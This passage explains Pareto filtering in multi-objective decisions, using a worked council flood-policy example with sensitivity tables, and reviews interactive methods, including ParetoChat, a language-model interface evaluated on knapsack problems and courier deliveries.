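All these methods assume that the best policy is on the frontier. Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, argue that it may not be. They constructed six design problems, each with two measured quantities and either one or two people whose preferences they specified in full. For each problem, they calculated four frontiers, one for each combination of minimising and maximising the two quantities. In three of the six problems, the option with the highest total preference was not on any of the four frontiers.

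In one of these problems, the achievable results fill a disc, and one person prefers a middle value of both quantities, which could be staffing level and completion time. The four frontiers together make up the edge of the disc, so none of them contains the preferred point, which lies inside.

In another problem, one person always wants more of the first quantity and another always wants less, while both prefer the same middle value of the second. If their preferences for the first quantity are linear, the option with the highest weighted total is on the edge of the disc, and the filter keeps it. If those preferences are curved, the total peaks at a middle value of the first quantity, so the best option is inside the disc and the filter removes it.

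Özer and Wolfert conclude that people should not rely on Pareto filtering to find the best option. They recommend their own method, which combines everyone's preferences and then maximises the total over all the options. They acknowledge that this method finds the best option by construction, and that three failures in six invented problems do not show how often failures occur in practice.

However, the quantities in the failed problems are not objectives in the sense dominance requires, because more of them is not always better or always worse. For someone who wants a room at 20 degrees, the objective is closeness to 20 degrees, not heat or cold. If the engineers score both quantities in the disc by closeness to their preferred values, the point inside is best on both and becomes the only efficient option.

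The same fix works for the two people who disagree if we treat each person's satisfaction with each quantity as a separate objective. The total preference is then a weighted sum of these objectives with positive weights. The best option is always efficient, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total.

The criticism does apply to anyone who has a program minimise or maximise raw measurements. The habitat column in the flood table would have this fault if it recorded water depth in a meadow where wading birds need shallow water but not dry ground. Özer and Wolfert's alternative also requires a preference curve and a weight for every person and quantity before the search begins, and a council that could supply these would have little need for a ranking.

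Uncertain outcomes can cause a similar loss even when the objectives are well chosen. Osika and colleagues note that the frontier can be incomplete if people care about the result they actually get and not only about the average. Suppose two plans are equal on safety and habitat, but one is certain to score 45 on savings and the other has an even chance of 0 or 100. The risky plan has a higher average, 50, so it dominates the certain plan, and the filter removes the certain one. If a score of 0 would bankrupt the town, it needs the plan that was removed. The town could keep that plan by adding worst-case savings as a fourth objective.

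### Checking the result of a ranking

To check how much its choice depends on the ranking, a council can swap each pair of neighbouring objectives in turn and reapply the filter. With three objectives, this takes two extra runs.

| Reading of the ranking | Safety, savings, habitat | Savings and habitat swapped | Safety and savings swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | P1 | P2 | P7 |
| Tolerance of 5 on the top objective | P4 | P2 | P6 |
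| Targets of 85, 60 and 45 | P4 | P4 | P4 |
| Order of weights (partial-sum test) | P1, P2, P3, P4, P6, P8 | P2, P3, P4, P5, P8 | P6, P7, P8 |

The targets are for safety, savings and habitat, and the lowest-ranked objective has none. P4 wins under all three orders because it meets all the targets, so councillors don't need to agree on the ranking, only on the targets. If the safety target rose to 91, P3 would win under the original order.

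With a tolerance, the choice changes after each swap. The council should then ask which swaps are plausible. If everyone agrees that safety comes first but some would put habitat second, the disagreement is between P4 and P2, which the councillors can compare directly. P4 saves 55 points more, while P2 is 5 points better on both safety and habitat.

The tolerance also needs checking. A council that picked a safety tolerance of 5 as a round number is at the edge of the range that selects P4, and a tolerance of 4 would select P3. The choice of policy is much less sensitive to the savings tolerance. If the safety tolerance stays at 5, P4 has the best habitat score among the remaining policies for any savings tolerance below 55 points.

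The most useful check is to list what each discarded policy would have gained and lost. The table does this for P4.

| Choice instead of P4 | Safety | Savings | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +5 | −50 | −25 |
| P2 | +5 | −55 | +5 |
| P3 | +4 | −10 | −15 |
| P5 | −5 | −30 | +25 |
| P6 | −10 | +15 | −5 |
| P7 | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| P8 | −30 | −5 | +40 |

None of these is clearly a good trade. P8 has the best ratio, gaining 40 points and losing 35 in total. The same list for P1 included P3, which gained 50 points and lost 1, so the council could have seen from it that strict priority had gone wrong. The list also provides information that a single remaining policy can't, and the council can still keep its ranking.

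For a frontier with thousands of policies, the council could ask to see only the policy with the largest gain on each objective. Here that means P1 or P2 for safety, P7 for savings and P8 for habitat. These policies are extreme, so the list should also include those with the best ratio of gains to losses, which are more likely to change the council's mind.

### Revising the choice step by step

Interactive methods include this kind of checking in the search. In the NIMBUS method, a person looks at one solution and says which objectives should improve, which should stay as they are and which may get worse. In a reference-point method, the person can set new targets after seeing each solution. In Zionts and Wallenius's method, the person chooses between pairs of solutions, and the method calculates weights that fit those choices. NAUTILUS deliberately starts from a poor solution, so people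 can make improvements before they have to sacrifice anything.

*ParetoChat* lets people make such requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into weights, priorities or desired scores, and an optimisation program finds a matching solution. The paper compared it with NIMBUS and a reference-point method, with another language model as the decision maker. That model received the value of each solution it inspected, but not the formula used to calculate it, and could call each method up to 15 times.

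The tests covered knapsack problems with two, three and four objectives, and a two-objective problem of dividing elements into groups. The table shows averages over 30 runs for weighted-sum values. The value gap is the shortfall from the best solution, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst values on the frontier.

| Problem | NIMBUS: solutions inspected, gap | Reference point: solutions inspected, gap | ParetoChat: solutions inspected, gap |
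|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 14.0, 1.0% | 13.3, 2.8% | 5.3, 0.8% |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 17.8, 6.4% | 18.1, 1.6% | 6.1, 4.2% |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 14.8, 6.2% | 19.5, 1.6% | 5.6, 6.5% |
| Grouping, 2 objectives | 10.5, 0.3% | 9.5, 0.4% | 5.6, 0.4% |

The three-objective frontiers had nearly 5,000 points on average, so a gap of 4.2% after inspecting about six of them is a good result. But ParetoChat found the best solution in only one of those 30 runs. Instructing the simulated decision maker to make at least 15 attempts raised this to nine runs and cut the gap to 1.7%, with about eleven solutions inspected. When the value depended on squared distances from the ideal scores, ParetoChat had the largest gap of the three methods on every problem.

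The simulated decision maker's values followed a fixed formula, so the tests measure how quickly a method finds a known kind of optimum. They can't show whether people learn what they want by seeing the trade-offs, which is the main reason to use an interactive method. None of the comparisons included a method that ranks the objectives just once. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so newer models may translate requests better.

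The paper's application to courier deliveries comes closer to the council's problem. The data came from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose software accepts only weights or priorities. In one city, 284 couriers had 349 orders to deliver. When the user asked to minimise delivery delay, that objective was ranked first and the other two shared one priority group, which gave a total delay of 144 minutes and 381 minutes of travel to pickups. The user later asked for something near an intermediate solution, which gave a delay of 158 minutes and 350 minutes of travel. The user could then see that 14 more minutes of delay would save 31 minutes of travel, which the priority order alone had not shown.

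In the same session, the user asked to minimise travel time to pickups in almost the same words as before, but the language model produced weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of a priority order. *ParetoChat* recommends showing the settings behind each solution so that users can correct them.
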